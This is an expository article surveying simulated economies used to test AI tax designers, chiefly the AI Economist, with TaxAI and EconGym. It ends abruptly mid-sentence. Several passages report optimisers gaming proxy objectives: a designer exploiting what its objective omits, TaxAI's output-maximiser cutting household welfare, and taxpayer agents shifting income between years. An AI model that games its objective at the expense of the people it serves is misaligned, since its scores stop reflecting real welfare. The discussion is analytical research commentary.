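# Simulated economies of learning agents as tests for AI that optimises policy

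## What a simulated economy contains and what it is used to test

A simulated economy is a computer program with goods, money, rules of exchange and agents that act for their own gain. Economists have written such programs for decades to study markets, housing and the distribution of wealth. More recently, researchers have used them to test artificial intelligence. They let an AI system set tax rates or run a shop, and record what it does and how the other participants react. In these tests, an agent is a participant, such as a worker, buyer, seller or shop manager, whose choices are made by an AI model.

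Every such test has an environment with rules, agents with goals, and a score. Often there is also a policy maker who can change the rules. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, sketches a small foreign-exchange market with a thousand households, twenty firms and five banks. The exchange rate starts at 1.00, and the household account opens with 1,000 in cash and no foreign currency. In each round, a household sees the exchange rate, the volume of trade and its own holdings, and then buys, sells or holds. The program rejects any order the household cannot pay for, finds one price at which the remaining orders clear, moves cash and currency between the accounts, and publishes the new figures.

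In their notation, the state of the economy at any moment is *s* = (*x*, *z*, *b*, *I*), where *x* is economy-wide figures such as prices and employment, *z* is what each agent owns and owes, *b* is what each agent believes, and *I* is the rules in force. In each round, agents revise *b* and choose their actions, which change *z*, and the market mechanism then determines the new *x*. Most simulations keep *I* fixed. A policy maker is anything that changes *I*, such as a tax designer, an AI that sets tax rates to maximise a stated social objective.

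### Objectives, proxies and training by reward

The objective is the quantity that an agent or a tax designer is told or trained to maximise. One simulation usually has several objectives, which may conflict. A worker may maximise income after tax minus a penalty for effort, while the tax designer maximises some measure of welfare across all the workers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes utility, which economists try to recover from the choices of real people, from reward, which in machine learning is a function that somebody wrote down. A simulated worker's dislike of work, for example, is a penalty that a programmer included in the reward.

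Most objectives are also proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. One model that Rawat surveys has a simulated central bank whose reward falls with the squared distance of inflation from 2% and of unemployment from 4.5%. These are sensible things for a central bank to watch, but the public's welfare also depends on things the formula leaves out. A system can therefore improve its score without making the public better off, and a powerful optimiser is better than a weak one at finding ways to do so.

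Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model is adjusted to earn more of a numerical reward. Brusatin and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Rawat describes, give a case simple enough to follow by hand. Their economy has 1,000 worker households, 100 firms that make consumer goods, 20 that make capital goods, and a bank. Some of the consumer-goods firms learn. Each of these keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in (its price and its stock relative to the market average) and a column for every adjustment it can make to price and output. A cell holds the firm's current estimate, *Q*, of the profit that will follow from making that adjustment in that situation. After each period the firm corrects one cell:

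*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + β max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

The reward *r* is the profit just earned, relative to the firm's assets, with a penalty for bankruptcy. The last term is the highest estimate available in the new situation *s′*, and β sets how much the future counts. α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The firm usually takes the action with the highest *Q*, but occasionally takes a random one so that it can learn about prices it has not tried. It learns which prices are good only from the rewards it receives. In larger simulations, where there are too many situations to list, a neural network replaces the table, but the reward works the same way.

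A language-model agent, by contrast, runs on a large language model that has already been trained, mostly on text. The researcher gives it written instructions that state its role, its objective, and the actions and tools it can use. No reward adjusts the model during the run. The objective is only an instruction, so the researcher has to test how consistently the agent follows it. Han and colleagues cite evidence that language models show systematic biases in economic tasks that depend on preferences, and behave more rationally in some tasks that depend on beliefs. They conclude that describing a persona in the prompt does not make an agent a credible household, and that researchers have to check how it behaves.

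### Two meanings of "policy", three of "learning"

Rawat notes that economists use "policy" to mean a rule that a government or regulator sets, which forms part of the environment in which everyone else acts. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any agent's decision rule, a function from what the agent observes to what it does. A shopkeeper's habit of cutting prices on Fridays is a policy in this sense.

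"Policy-optimising AI" can mean a system that sets rules for others, such as the tax designer that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained in *The AI Economist*. It can also mean an agent that tries to run its own business well under rules it cannot change, such as the language model that manages a simulated vending-machine business in Vending-Bench. The business manager does well if its account grows. The tax designer is harder to score because it earns nothing for itself, and its score depends on how taxpayers respond to its rates. A poor score may mean that the rates are bad, or only that the taxpayers have not yet learned to respond to them.

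"Learning" is even more ambiguous. Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the changes remain after the episode ends. A language model can also adapt without changing its weights, by using information in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. If the window contains a record of the last ten customers refusing to pay three dollars, the model may set a lower price next. Once that record drops out of the window, the model can no longer use it. An agent can get around this limit by keeping notes. For example, it can record in a file that a certain supplier delivers late, then read the file before placing its next order.

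Most of the language models that run simulated shops, or trade with one another in a test such as Magentic Marketplace, learn only through their context and their notes. Han and colleagues report that agents' beliefs and memory usually change from round to round while the underlying model stays fixed. They find far fewer systems whose agents build up lasting new skills or strategies. A network that learned from reward may also be fixed during evaluation, since researchers commonly freeze the weights after training.

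A simulated taxpayer that began with no knowledge of taxes and found a loophole over many repetitions did so because the loophole was profitable. If a language model exploits the same loophole in its first week, its behaviour alone does not show whether it worked the loophole out from the incentives or repeated what its training text contains about taxpayers.

### Why anyone simulates

Governments can seldom test a new tax schedule by simply trying it. Zheng and colleagues observe that opportunities for rigorous experiments with real policies are limited and that such experiments raise ethical questions. Historical data do not show what would have happened under taxes that were never levied. Theory can predict this, but only for economies simple enough to solve on paper. For economies that run over several periods, they report that theory has produced concrete results only for the two-period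 case.

Past data have a further defect, which economists call the Lucas critique after Robert Lucas's 1976 paper. The habits that a statistician finds in historical data are partly responses to the policies then in force. When the policy changes, the habits change too, so the old correlations fail when someone uses them to choose a new policy. Fort Knox is a common illustration. Nobody has ever robbed it, so the data show no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies, and a naive analyst would conclude that the guards are unnecessary. Lucas's original target was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and a central bank might have hoped to achieve permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. But firms would come to expect the inflation and would change their hiring accordingly.

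Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy change does not change (what people want, what they can produce and what resources they have) and to work out afresh how people would behave under each policy. In a simulation with learning agents, the researcher does this by fixing the agents' goals and possible actions, changing the tax rates, and letting the agents learn again.

Using AI does not by itself protect against Lucas's objection. Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024), another case from Rawat's survey, fitted a neural network to American data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a central-bank agent inside it. The interest-rate rule the agent learned cut the bank's loss by more than 35% against both the usual textbook rules and the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. That figure depends on the assumption that households and firms would have behaved under the new rule as they did under the old one,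 which Lucas disputed. They also ran the learned rules through eleven other models of the economy, and inflation and output varied less there than under the textbook benchmark. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence still comes from models.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because taxpayers and tax designer adapt to each other. This seems right within the simulation but goes too far as a claim about real taxation. The simulated taxpayers do respond to every change of rates, but they do so by maximising a utility function that the researchers chose, using a list of actions that the researchers wrote. The list does not include hiding income, so no tax schedule can lead to evasion in the simulation. Rawat similarly cautions that the ranking of the learned taxes above their rivals depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on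 the absence of responses outside the modelled actions. The method avoids the mistake of holding behaviour fixed, but it can still be wrong about what people want or are able to do. Where language models play the taxpayers, the critique arguably applies again, since their reactions to a new tax derive from text about how people reacted to old ones.

### Agents that follow rules and agents that learn

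Agents in the older simulations mostly did not learn. In a classic agent-based model, the modeller writes each behavioural rule in advance. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built in the 1990s, agents on a grid walk to the richest free patch of sugar they can see and eat it. This behaviour produces a skewed distribution of wealth that was not programmed in. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, review the field that grew from such work, across markets, labour, development and public policy, and stress its use in relaxing the assumptions of standard economic models.

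Zheng and colleagues argue that rule-based agents are often too rigid for testing policy. An agent with a rule to work eight hours will do so under any tax. They concede that rule-based models can be much larger (one study of the housing market used millions of agents, while their own main simulation used four or ten) and that hand-written rules can capture irrational behaviour, which an agent trained to maximise utility will not show. The distinction between rule-based and learning agents is not always sharp, because modellers sometimes use optimisation to obtain the rules.

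The experiment by Brusatin and colleagues allows a direct comparison between learning firms and rule-following ones. It began with an existing model in which a hundred consumer-goods firms used a hand-written rule to follow the trend in prices and quantities. The researchers replaced some of these firms with the table-keeping learners and left the rest of the economy unchanged. According to Rawat, the learners found three distinct strategies for making money, depending on how much competition they faced and how many other firms were learning. When each learner kept its own table, they separated into distinct strategic groups, and market power and profits rose. Total output also rose whenever the share of learners increased, though sometimes with larger swings. A regulator who had tested a competition rule on the original hundred firms would have seen none of these strategies. The particular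 results should be treated with caution, however, because Rawat warns that this literature is young and that few of its findings have been independently replicated.

Simulated economies also rarely have rules that adapt. Han and colleagues sorted 737 papers on simulated economies into six levels, ranging from fixed-rule agents through learning agents, language-model agents and economies whose institutions change to simulations continuously corrected with new real-world data. The great majority are on the lowest three levels. Economies with changing rules, which include those with a tax designer, are rare, and continuous correction against real data is almost absent. Language models did most of the sorting, from 7,836 candidates, and the researchers checked the doubtful cases by hand. The exact counts should therefore be treated with some caution, but the imbalance is too large for a few misfiled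 papers to reverse it.

### What a test has to answer

A score that has stopped rising is weak evidence that the optimiser reached its objective. Rawat remarks that in most of this work, convergence means only that training no longer changed the agents' behaviour, not that the result has been shown to be an equilibrium, a state in which no participant could gain by acting differently. A better check is to freeze all the agents but one, retrain that one from scratch, and measure how much more it can earn. The optimiser's score also needs to be compared with the scores of other policies, such as a tax schedule from economic theory or no tax at all, because a welfare score means little on its own.

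Researchers cannot tell from the score how the agents exploited the rules. Zheng and colleagues report that their tax designer raised welfare even while high earners were shifting income between years to pay less tax, which they could see only by comparing each agent's income year by year. If an exploit never appears, the result is harder to interpret, because the agents may have had no action that would let them attempt it.

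Whether either result would hold outside the program is a question of transfer, the degree to which a finding from a simulation holds among real people, firms or markets. Zheng and colleagues say they do not mean their conclusions for the real world, because the simulation lacks grounding in real data and has few agents. More training inside the same simulation cannot fix that. Evidence of transfer has to come from people who face the same rules, from market records, or from a real business that an AI runs.

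## Building a tax designer: the economy, the objective and the training

The AI Economist is the founding work on tax designers trained by reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce Research and Harvard released it as a preprint in April 2020 and published a revised version in *Science Advances* in May 2022. Later systems have larger populations and more realistic economies, but they still need the same parts: an economy in which work pays, an objective for the designer, a way to train the designer and the taxpayers together, and rival tax schedules to compare with the designer's.

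### An economy of wood, stone and houses

The AI Economist's main economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of squares, 25 by 25 for four agents and 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares, and an agent collects a unit by moving onto its square. With one unit of each, an agent can build a house, which earns it coins equal to its building skill, a fixed number between 10 and 30. Building is the only activity that adds new coins to the simulation. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues explained these coins as the value of the builder's houses to a wider economy outside the simulation.

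Agents can also sell wood and stone to one another through a continuous double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers post offers at any time and the program matches them. Each order is for one unit, at a whole number of coins from 0 to 10, and expires after 50 steps. When a bid meets or exceeds an asking price, the trade uses the price of the earlier order. For example, if one seller asks 3 coins for a stone, another asks 7, and a buyer then bids 8, the buyer gets the cheaper stone for 3. Each agent chooses from 50 actions at every step: 44 possible orders, four directions of movement, building and doing nothing.

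Every action except doing nothing costs effort. The settings that Zheng and colleagues listed in a 2021 preprint are 0.21 units for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. An agent's utility at any moment is

*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − *L*

where *C* is the coins it holds after tax, *L* is the effort it has spent so far, and η is 0.23. The exponent makes an extra coin worth less to a rich agent than to a poor one. To an agent with 1,000 coins, one more is worth about 0.2 units of utility. If that agent's skill is 10, another house brings it about 2.0 units and costs 2.1 in building effort alone, so it does better to stop. If its skill is 22, the house brings about 4.5 units and is still worth building.

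A complete run of the economy, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the designer sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The bracket boundaries are fixed. They follow the American federal income tax of 2018, with one coin standing for $1,000. At the end of the year an agent with income *z* owes

*T*(*z*) = Σ τ_*j* × (the part of *z* that lies in bracket *j*)

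where τ_*j* is the marginal rate in bracket *j*. Under the American rates, an income of 130 coins would owe 10% on the first 9.7 coins, 12% on the next 29.8, 22% on the next 44.7 and 24% on the remaining 45.8, or 25.4 coins in all. An agent's income is simply the change in its coins over the year. The program then divides the revenue equally among all the agents.

This rebate has a side effect that matters only in very small economies. Each agent gets back a share 1/*N* of its own tax, where *N* is the number of agents, so with four agents a marginal rate of 80% takes only 60%. The builder with a skill of 22 and 1,000 coins would keep 8.8 of the 22 coins from its next house. Those coins are worth about 1.8 units of utility to it, so it would stop building. In a country of millions, the refund is negligible and the full 80% would apply. A rate learned among four agents therefore overstates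 the disincentive those agents faced.

Before adding any taxes, Zheng and colleagues trained the agents in a free market, and the agents specialised. In the 2020 version, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. The two least skilled gave up building, and one gathered wood while the other gathered stone. The most skilled spent almost all its time building, with materials it bought from the others. The remaining agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling. Under the utility formula, one would expect this switch from a middling builder, since each further coin is worth less to it while a house takes the same effort as before.

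The program doesn't assign these roles. Zheng and colleagues attribute them entirely to differences in skill, which slightly overstates the case because starting positions also contribute in the 2022 version. The least skilled agents start in the quarter of the map with wood, the next in the quarter with stone, and the best builders in a quarter with no resources, which gives them an extra reason to buy. In 2020, however, the researchers assigned starting positions at random and found a similar division of labour, so skill is probably the main cause.

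### What the designer maximises

Zheng and colleagues trained designers for two different objectives. One is the product of equality and productivity. It starts from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that adds up the gaps between every pair of people:

gini = Σ_*i* Σ_*j* |*C*_*i* − *C*_*j*| / (2*N* Σ_*i* *C*_*i*)

equality = 1 − gini × *N* / (*N* − 1)

productivity = Σ_*i* *C*_*i*

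objective = equality × productivity

The factor *N*/(*N* − 1) makes equality run from exactly 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same.

If four agents earn 10, 20, 40 and 130 coins, a flat tax of 30% raises 60 coins. Each agent therefore receives a rebate of 15.

| Income | Tax at 30% | Rebate | Income after tax and rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 20 | 6 | 15 | 29 |
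| 40 | 12 | 15 | 43 |
| 130 | 39 | 15 | 106 |

Before the tax, the Gini index is 0.475 and equality is 0.367. The objective is equality multiplied by the total of 200 coins, which gives 73.3. The tax shrinks every gap by 30% and leaves the total unchanged, so equality rises to 0.557 and the objective to 111.3.

If nobody changed their behaviour, the best tax rate would be 100%, which would close all the gaps and raise the objective to 200. But people who keep less of what they earn may work less. If all four incomes shrink in proportion, the 30% tax is an improvement only if total output falls by less than about 34%. When Zheng and colleagues tried complete redistribution on their learning agents, the result was almost perfect equality, but the agents produced so little that the overall score was much worse than under ordinary taxes.

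The other objective is an average of the agents' utilities, weighted in proportion to 1/*C*_*i* so that poorer agents count for more. Zheng and colleagues called this objective "utilitarian" in 2022, but classical utilitarianism weights everyone equally, and the 2020 version had used the word in that sense.

The two objectives can conflict. The weighted average falls if people have to work harder for the same coins, because utility includes effort, whereas the product counts only coins. The product also treats a 1% rise in the equality index as exactly compensating for a 1% fall in output, however rich or equal the society already is. Few people would accept that trade-off in every case, and training cannot correct it, because the designer learns only from the objective it is given.

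### Training both sides at once

The problem the designer faces has one optimisation inside another. It must choose rates τ to maximise

*W*(τ, *b*\*(τ))

where *W* is the objective and *b*\*(τ) is the behaviour that serves the taxpayers best under those rates. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader moves first and the followers respond. In principle one could take each possible tax schedule in turn, train the taxpayers under it until they stopped improving, and keep the schedule with the best score. The designer can choose among 21 rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, in each of seven brackets. That makes about 1.8 billion schedules, each of which would need a training run of its own.

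Zheng and colleagues instead train the taxpayers and the designer together. They run 30 copies of the economy in parallel and, after every 200 steps, update both the taxpayers' network and the designer's network based on what has just happened. "Two-level learning" therefore describes the structure of the problem, not a training loop nested inside another.

Learning of this kind is unstable because each side keeps changing the task the other is trying to learn. A taxpayer may learn that a fifth house is worth building just before the designer raises the tax rate that applies to it. A tax schedule that scores well at first may score worse once the taxpayers learn a better response to it. Both sides also explore by trying random actions, so a drop in output after a tax rise may come only from an agent's experimenting.

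Zheng and colleagues deal with this by introducing the difficulties one at a time.

The first phase of training includes only the taxpayers, with no taxes, and lasts 50 million steps (the table of settings in the 2021 preprint gives 25 million). Effort reduces an agent's utility, and this penalty starts low and rises gradually. A new agent acts at random and has to collect wood, collect stone and then build before it earns anything, whereas nearly every action reduces its utility straight away. Under the full penalty, an agent that only wandered for a whole episode would use 210 units of effort, while a first house at the lowest skill adds fewer than 8 units of utility. Such an agent would learn to stand still. It would then keep standing still, because proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an agent only on its current behaviour, and an agent that never builds can't learn what building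 earns.

The second training phase introduces taxes and lasts a billion steps. The maximum tax rate starts at 10% and rises to 100% over 27 million steps. The danger is the same as with effort. An untrained designer picks rates more or less at random, and a rate of 95% would take away nearly all the reward for work when agents were only beginning to work well.

During the early part of this phase the designer's rates are also deliberately random. Its reward includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are:

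entropy = −E[log π(*a*|*o*)]

Here π(*a*|*o*) is the probability that the designer takes action *a* after observing *o*, and E is the average. While the bonus is large, the designer gets the most reward by spreading its choices across all the rates, so the taxpayers face many different schedules. Since they can observe the current rates, they learn how much to work under each kind of schedule, and can respond sensibly at once when the designer later tries a new one. The bonus shrinks over 50 million steps, and the designer starts to improve its rates at roughly 30 million.

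Social welfare falls early in the second phase, when taxes are introduced at rates that are still random. It then rises, with large swings, until it exceeds welfare under the rival schedules. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the entropy bonus too quickly, so that the designer began to optimise early, it failed to improve at all. They attribute this to taxpayers who respond badly and so distort the designer's score. For example, if the agents have not yet learned to build more when taxes are low, low taxes might appear to have no benefit, and the designer might abandon them. The taxpayers would then get little practice under low taxes, so the designer's mistake may never be detected.

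Two further settings make the designer learn more slowly than the taxpayers. In each round of training, the designer's network receives four updates while the taxpayers' network receives forty, and the designer's learning rate is a third of the taxpayers'. The taxpayers all share a single network but behave differently because its inputs include each agent's own skill, goods and surroundings. The designer sees market prices, what each agent owns and what each earned last year, but, much like a real tax authority, it cannot observe skill or effort.

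### The Saez formula as a rival

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no tax, with the American rates of 2018 and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. Under each rival the taxpayers trained afresh. The Saez formula gives the best marginal rate at income *z* as

τ(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) *e*(*z*))

If a government slightly raises the marginal tax rate at income *z*, everyone with an income above *z* pays more, and the government can share out the money. *G*(*z*) measures how much society values a coin held by those richer people relative to one held by the average person, so society gains 1 − *G*(*z*) from each coin moved. But people with incomes near *z* now have less reason to earn. The size of that loss depends on *a*(*z*), the amount of income near *z* relative to the number of people above it, and on the elasticity *e*(*z*),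 which measures how strongly income responds to a change in the share of it that people keep.

The derivation assumes that everyone makes one decision and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. Zheng and colleagues first tested their designer in an economy that satisfies these assumptions, where 100 agents each choose once how many hours to work. Income is hours multiplied by skill, and utility is income after tax minus a penalty of 0.0005 × hours^3.5. Each agent's income is therefore proportional to the share kept raised to the power 0.4, which makes the elasticity 0.4 for everybody. Over five training runs from different random seeds, the designer set nearly the same rates as the Saez formula, and welfare did not differ significantly between the two. Both did much better than no tax or the American schedule. Because the designer contained no economic theory, this is good evidence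 that the training can find the correct answer in a case where that answer is already known.

### How much the learned taxes gained

No formula gives the best taxes in Gather-Trade-Build, so the learned taxes can only be compared with their rivals. Zheng and colleagues tested them in six versions of the economy. Two used an open map, with four or ten agents. The other four had ten agents on a map split in half by water, with wood and stone on one side and only stone on the other. These four differed in which agents started on the richer side. Each experiment used ten seeds on the open map and five on the split maps.

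On the open map with four agents, the learned taxes beat the Saez formula by 8% on the utilitarian objective and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The learned taxes had the higher average in all 36 comparisons, which covered all six versions, both objectives and the three rivals. The difference was statistically significant in all but the comparison with the American schedule on equality times productivity, on the split map where the two agents of middling skill had the richer half.

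Significance here means only that the result recurs when the same economy trains again from a different random start.

The percentages also deserve unequal weight, because Saez derived his formula for a weighted sum of utilities, not for equality times productivity. The utilitarian comparison is therefore fairer, and there the designer's gain shrinks from 8% to 2% as the economy grows from four agents to ten. Two economy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a large gain in an economy of millions. With ten agents, the American schedule often beat Saez's on equality times productivity, so the margin over Saez can overstate the margin over the best rival.

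The 2020 version reported a larger gain. Its learned taxes scored 1,664 on equality times productivity, 16% above the Saez formula's 1,435. No tax scored 1,278 and the American schedule 1,261. Compared with no tax, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and reduced output by 11%. In 2020 the researchers used an elasticity estimated from recent incomes in the Saez formula. For the 2022 version they tried a range of elasticities in each economy and kept the one that gave the formula its best score. They also made other changes, including to the length of training, but the new way of choosing the elasticity probably explains at least part of the fall from 16% to 12%, which makes the later figure the better one to cite.

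The learned schedules look odd. With four agents on the open map, the highest marginal rates apply to incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest to the brackets just below and just above. The American rates rise steadily with income, while Saez's rates in this economy mostly decrease. Under the learned taxes, the most skilled agent transfers 46% more to the others than under the rival schedules, and the least skilled earn 9% more from trade. Zheng and colleagues say that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates.

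Repeated runs in the same economy produced similar schedules, so the pattern is not an accident of one run. The median distance between these schedules was 0.15, compared with 0.57 between schedules from different economies. On the split maps, the tax on incomes from 204 to 510 coins was lower than the taxes on small incomes when the two best builders had the richer half, and higher when they did not. The researchers rightly see this as adaptability, but it also means there is no particular reason to expect a schedule learned on one map to work on another. A government could borrow only the method from this research, and would have to run it on a model of its own economy.

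### Why the Saez formula needed the wrong elasticity

To measure elasticity, Zheng and colleagues trained the four agents under a series of flat taxes and compared total income with the share of it the agents kept. The standard regression gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez formula produced its best results with a value of about 3.

For the four incomes of 10, 20, 40 and 130 and the flat tax of 30%, an elasticity of 0.87 would reduce output by about 27%, but the objective would still rise from 73 to about 82. With an elasticity of 3, output would fall by about 66% and the objective would drop to 38. In the Saez formula, a higher elasticity means lower rates. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, for example, the best rate is 31% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 12% with an elasticity of 3.

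The formula works better with an elasticity of 3, which exaggerates how strongly the agents respond, because it leaves something out. Zheng and colleagues argue that it leaves out trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the best builder constructs fewer houses and buys less wood and stone. Prices and the number of trades fall. The two least skilled agents lose income, although they never earn enough to pay that rate. Similarly, in the 2020 version, the best builder gathered more of its own materials under Saez's taxes than under the learned taxes, so the others sold less to it.

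The regression could hardly have captured this fully, because it uses total income, and only building houses adds to that total. When a lower wood price lets the builder keep a coin that would otherwise have gone to a gatherer, total income stays the same but inequality grows. Using a higher elasticity lowers the tax on the builder, which happens to protect the gatherers' sales.

Trade very likely accounts for some of the gap, but the experiments do not show how much. The researchers also used one elasticity for all incomes, because their estimates at particular income levels were too noisy. And the formula covers a single period, whereas these agents live through ten tax years and can move income between them to pay less tax. Running the same economy with fixed prices, or with no market, would help separate these causes. Even a correctly measured elasticity can lead to bad tax rates if the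 formula ignores how one person's work affects another's income.

### Later designers and larger economies

The AI Economist has few taxpayers, and they cannot save. Its main tie to real data is that Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills and effort costs until incomes roughly followed the 2018 American distribution. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed *TaxAI* to remove these limits. They replaced wood and stone with the Bewley–Aiyagari model, a standard economic model in which households face unpredictable earnings and save to protect themselves. Each household decides how many hours to work and how much of its money to save. A firm turns labour and capital into goods, and a financial intermediary lends the savings to the firm and the government. The starting distribution comes from a 2022 survey of American household finances.

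This government can tax wealth as well as income. It does not set a rate for each bracket, however. Its income tax is

*T*(*i*) = *i* − (1 − τ) *i*^(1−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

where *i* is income, τ sets the general level of the tax and ξ sets how steeply it rises. The marginal rate under this formula is 1 − (1 − τ) *i*^(−ξ), which can only rise steadily with income or fall steadily. The uneven schedule that the AI Economist learned is impossible here. If an uneven schedule were best in TaxAI too, no amount of training would discover it.

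Mi and colleagues compared seven reinforcement-learning methods with a genetic algorithm, an older technique that keeps and varies the best of many candidate solutions, and with an economy without taxes. With 100 households and social welfare as the objective, the seven methods scored between 1,036 and 3,722. The method with the highest welfare produced output per head of 2.8 million, while another reached 17 million with about half the welfare. All seven faced the same economy and objective, so most must have stopped far short of the best policy, which a researcher who ran only one method could not have known.

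Independent PPO, for which Mi and colleagues cite the AI Economist, has the lowest of the seven scores. But that comparison concerns the learning algorithm, not the gradual introduction of effort and taxes that the original AI Economist depended on.

Reinforcement learning did not always perform best. With output as the objective and only ten households, the genetic algorithm reached an output per head about five times that of the best reinforcement learning method. With 100 households the two were close, and with 1,000 the genetic algorithm produced no result. The case for reinforcement learning therefore rests largely on its ability to handle many households, which varies between methods. TaxAI can simulate 10,000 households, but only two of the seven methods produced results at that scale.

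TaxAI also gives a clear example of a proxy improving while welfare falls. When the government's objective was output growth, one method raised output by inducing households to work more and consume less. Their savings grew, which gave the firm more capital to produce with, but their utility fell. The richest tenth ended with far higher utility than everyone else.

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the households and training the government. It holds the government's policy fixed while the households learn to respond to it, then improves the policy against those responses, and repeats. This follows the order of a Stackelberg game more closely than the AI Economist did. To keep the computation manageable, the paper uses a mean-field approximation, which replaces individual households with a distribution of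 how many are in each situation and what they do there. As Rawat explains, the number of interactions to compute then grows in proportion to the number of households rather than its square.

The researchers report that their method beat the AI Economist, the Saez formula, 2022 US taxes and no tax in the TaxAI economy. They also say that earlier work, including the AI Economist, neglected how households respond to policy. This is unfair to the AI Economist, because its taxpayers learn throughout, and the methods really differ in the order of training. According to Rawat, results got worse or training became less stable when the researchers removed either the leader–follower structure or the mean-field approximation. Exploitability, which measures how much participants could still gain by switching to their best response, fell steadily during training. This is better evidence of equilibrium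 than a score that has stopped rising, but it still shows only an approximate equilibrium, and largely the same group built both the simulator and the winning method.

A drawback of the mean-field approximation is that it treats each household as too small to affect anyone else. In Gather-Trade-Build, a single builder's purchases moved the price of wood for everyone, and the Saez formula failed because of that interaction. In a mean-field economy, rich households can still move a price together, but none can do so alone. The approximation therefore suits a national income tax fairly well, but it would be a poor fit for a town with one large employer.

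Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *EconGym*, a simulator that can address a wider range of questions. It has eleven types of participant, including central banks, pension authorities, monopolies, and households that age and retire. A user picks the types that a problem needs and decides whether each will make its choices by reinforcement learning, a language model, fixed rules or a method from economics. Mi, Yang and colleagues argue that the AI Economist's economy of wood and stone is so unlike a real one that the policies it learns transfer poorly. This is plausible, but they infer it from the simplicity of the economy rather than from testing those policies elsewhere. Adding more parts to a simulator also does not, by itself, make its policies transfer better.

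In EconGym's more complex tasks, the best performers were AI agents guided by classical economic methods, which somewhat weakens the case for learning everything from scratch. The AI Economist's designer started with no knowledge of economics and needed a billion steps to beat a formula from 2001 by 2% to 12%. If EconGym's result holds up, it would be sensible to next try a designer that starts from the formula and learns only the corrections, such as the effect of a builder's taxes on the price of wood.

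## Checking how taxpayers and the tax designer exploit the rules

High earners in the AI Economist practised tax gaming, lawfully moving income between years to pay less tax. A tax designer can also raise its score by exploiting something its objective leaves out, or by taxing agents who have not yet learned to respond.

### How high earners moved income between years

In one episode that Zheng and colleagues plotted in 2020, the most skilled agent alternated between years of high and low income. Over the ten years, it owed less tax than it would have owed had it earned its average income every year. For the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues made the same comparison over 400 episodes, the last 40 from each of ten training runs, and again found savings. In 2020 they had seen this gaming under both the learned taxes and the Saez formula, but not under the American schedule, where rates rise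 steadily with income.

Suppose an agent earns 320 coins over two years and can choose when to earn them. One schedule takes 0% of each year's income up to 40 coins, 50% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that. Its highest rate is in the middle, as in the schedule that the AI Economist learned. A progressive schedule with the same brackets takes 0%, 20% and 50%.

| Income in the two years | Tax at 0%, 50%, 10% | Tax at 0%, 20%, 50% |
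|---|---|---|
| 160 and 160 | 120 | 48 |
| 300 and 20 | 74 | 94 |
| 280 and 40 | 72 | 84 |

Bunching income into one year saves 46 coins under the first schedule and costs 46 under the progressive one. In general, if an agent with average income *m* moves *d* coins from one year to another, its total tax changes by

[*T*(*m* + *d*) − *T*(*m*)] − [*T*(*m*) − *T*(*m* − *d*)]

The first bracketed term is the tax on the coins added to the good year, and the second is the tax avoided in the lean year. Bunching saves tax when the average marginal rate on the *d* coins just above *m* is lower than on the *d* coins just below. In the example, the tax is 14 coins on the 140 coins above 160 and 60 coins on the 140 below. Bunching cannot save tax if marginal rates never fall as income rises.

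The measure that Zheng and colleagues used therefore could not have shown a saving under the American rates, whatever the agents did. Under falling rates, it can show a saving that no agent planned, because any unevenness in income tends to reduce the bill, even if the cause is only a shortage of stone. The regular swings in the 2020 episode look deliberate, but a stronger test would compare them with the swings under a flat tax, where the timing of income doesn't change the total tax.

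The rules of this economy also make gaming unusually easy. An agent can lower its income for the year by buying wood and stone, then raise the next year's income by building with them after the new year. Utility depends on accumulated coins, so a low-income year does no harm in itself. The main drawback of waiting is that training discounts a reward by about 18% if it arrives a year later. Real households have to buy food every year, and most employees cannot choose when their employer pays them, although business owners often have more control.

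The other taxpayers bear part of the cost. With four agents, the one that saves 46 coins of tax also loses a quarter of that in rebate, so it gains 34.5 coins. The other three each receive 11.5 coins less.

The designer should not necessarily close the loophole. In the example, the schedule with falling rates still collects 72 coins after the best possible gaming, while the progressive schedule collects 48 from an agent that does not game. The falling schedule also leaves the agent with 90% of each coin above 160, which gives it more reason to keep building. Zheng and colleagues report a similar result in the simulation, where the learned taxes lost more revenue as gaming increased but still raised more than any other schedule. Because the designer trained alongside agents that gamed its taxes, its score already included these losses.

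### What equality times productivity leaves out

The designer's objective has a gap that is hard to see in the formula. If *C*₁ is the wealth of the richest agent, *C*₂ that of the next and so on down to *C*_*N*, the sum of all the gaps in the Gini index becomes

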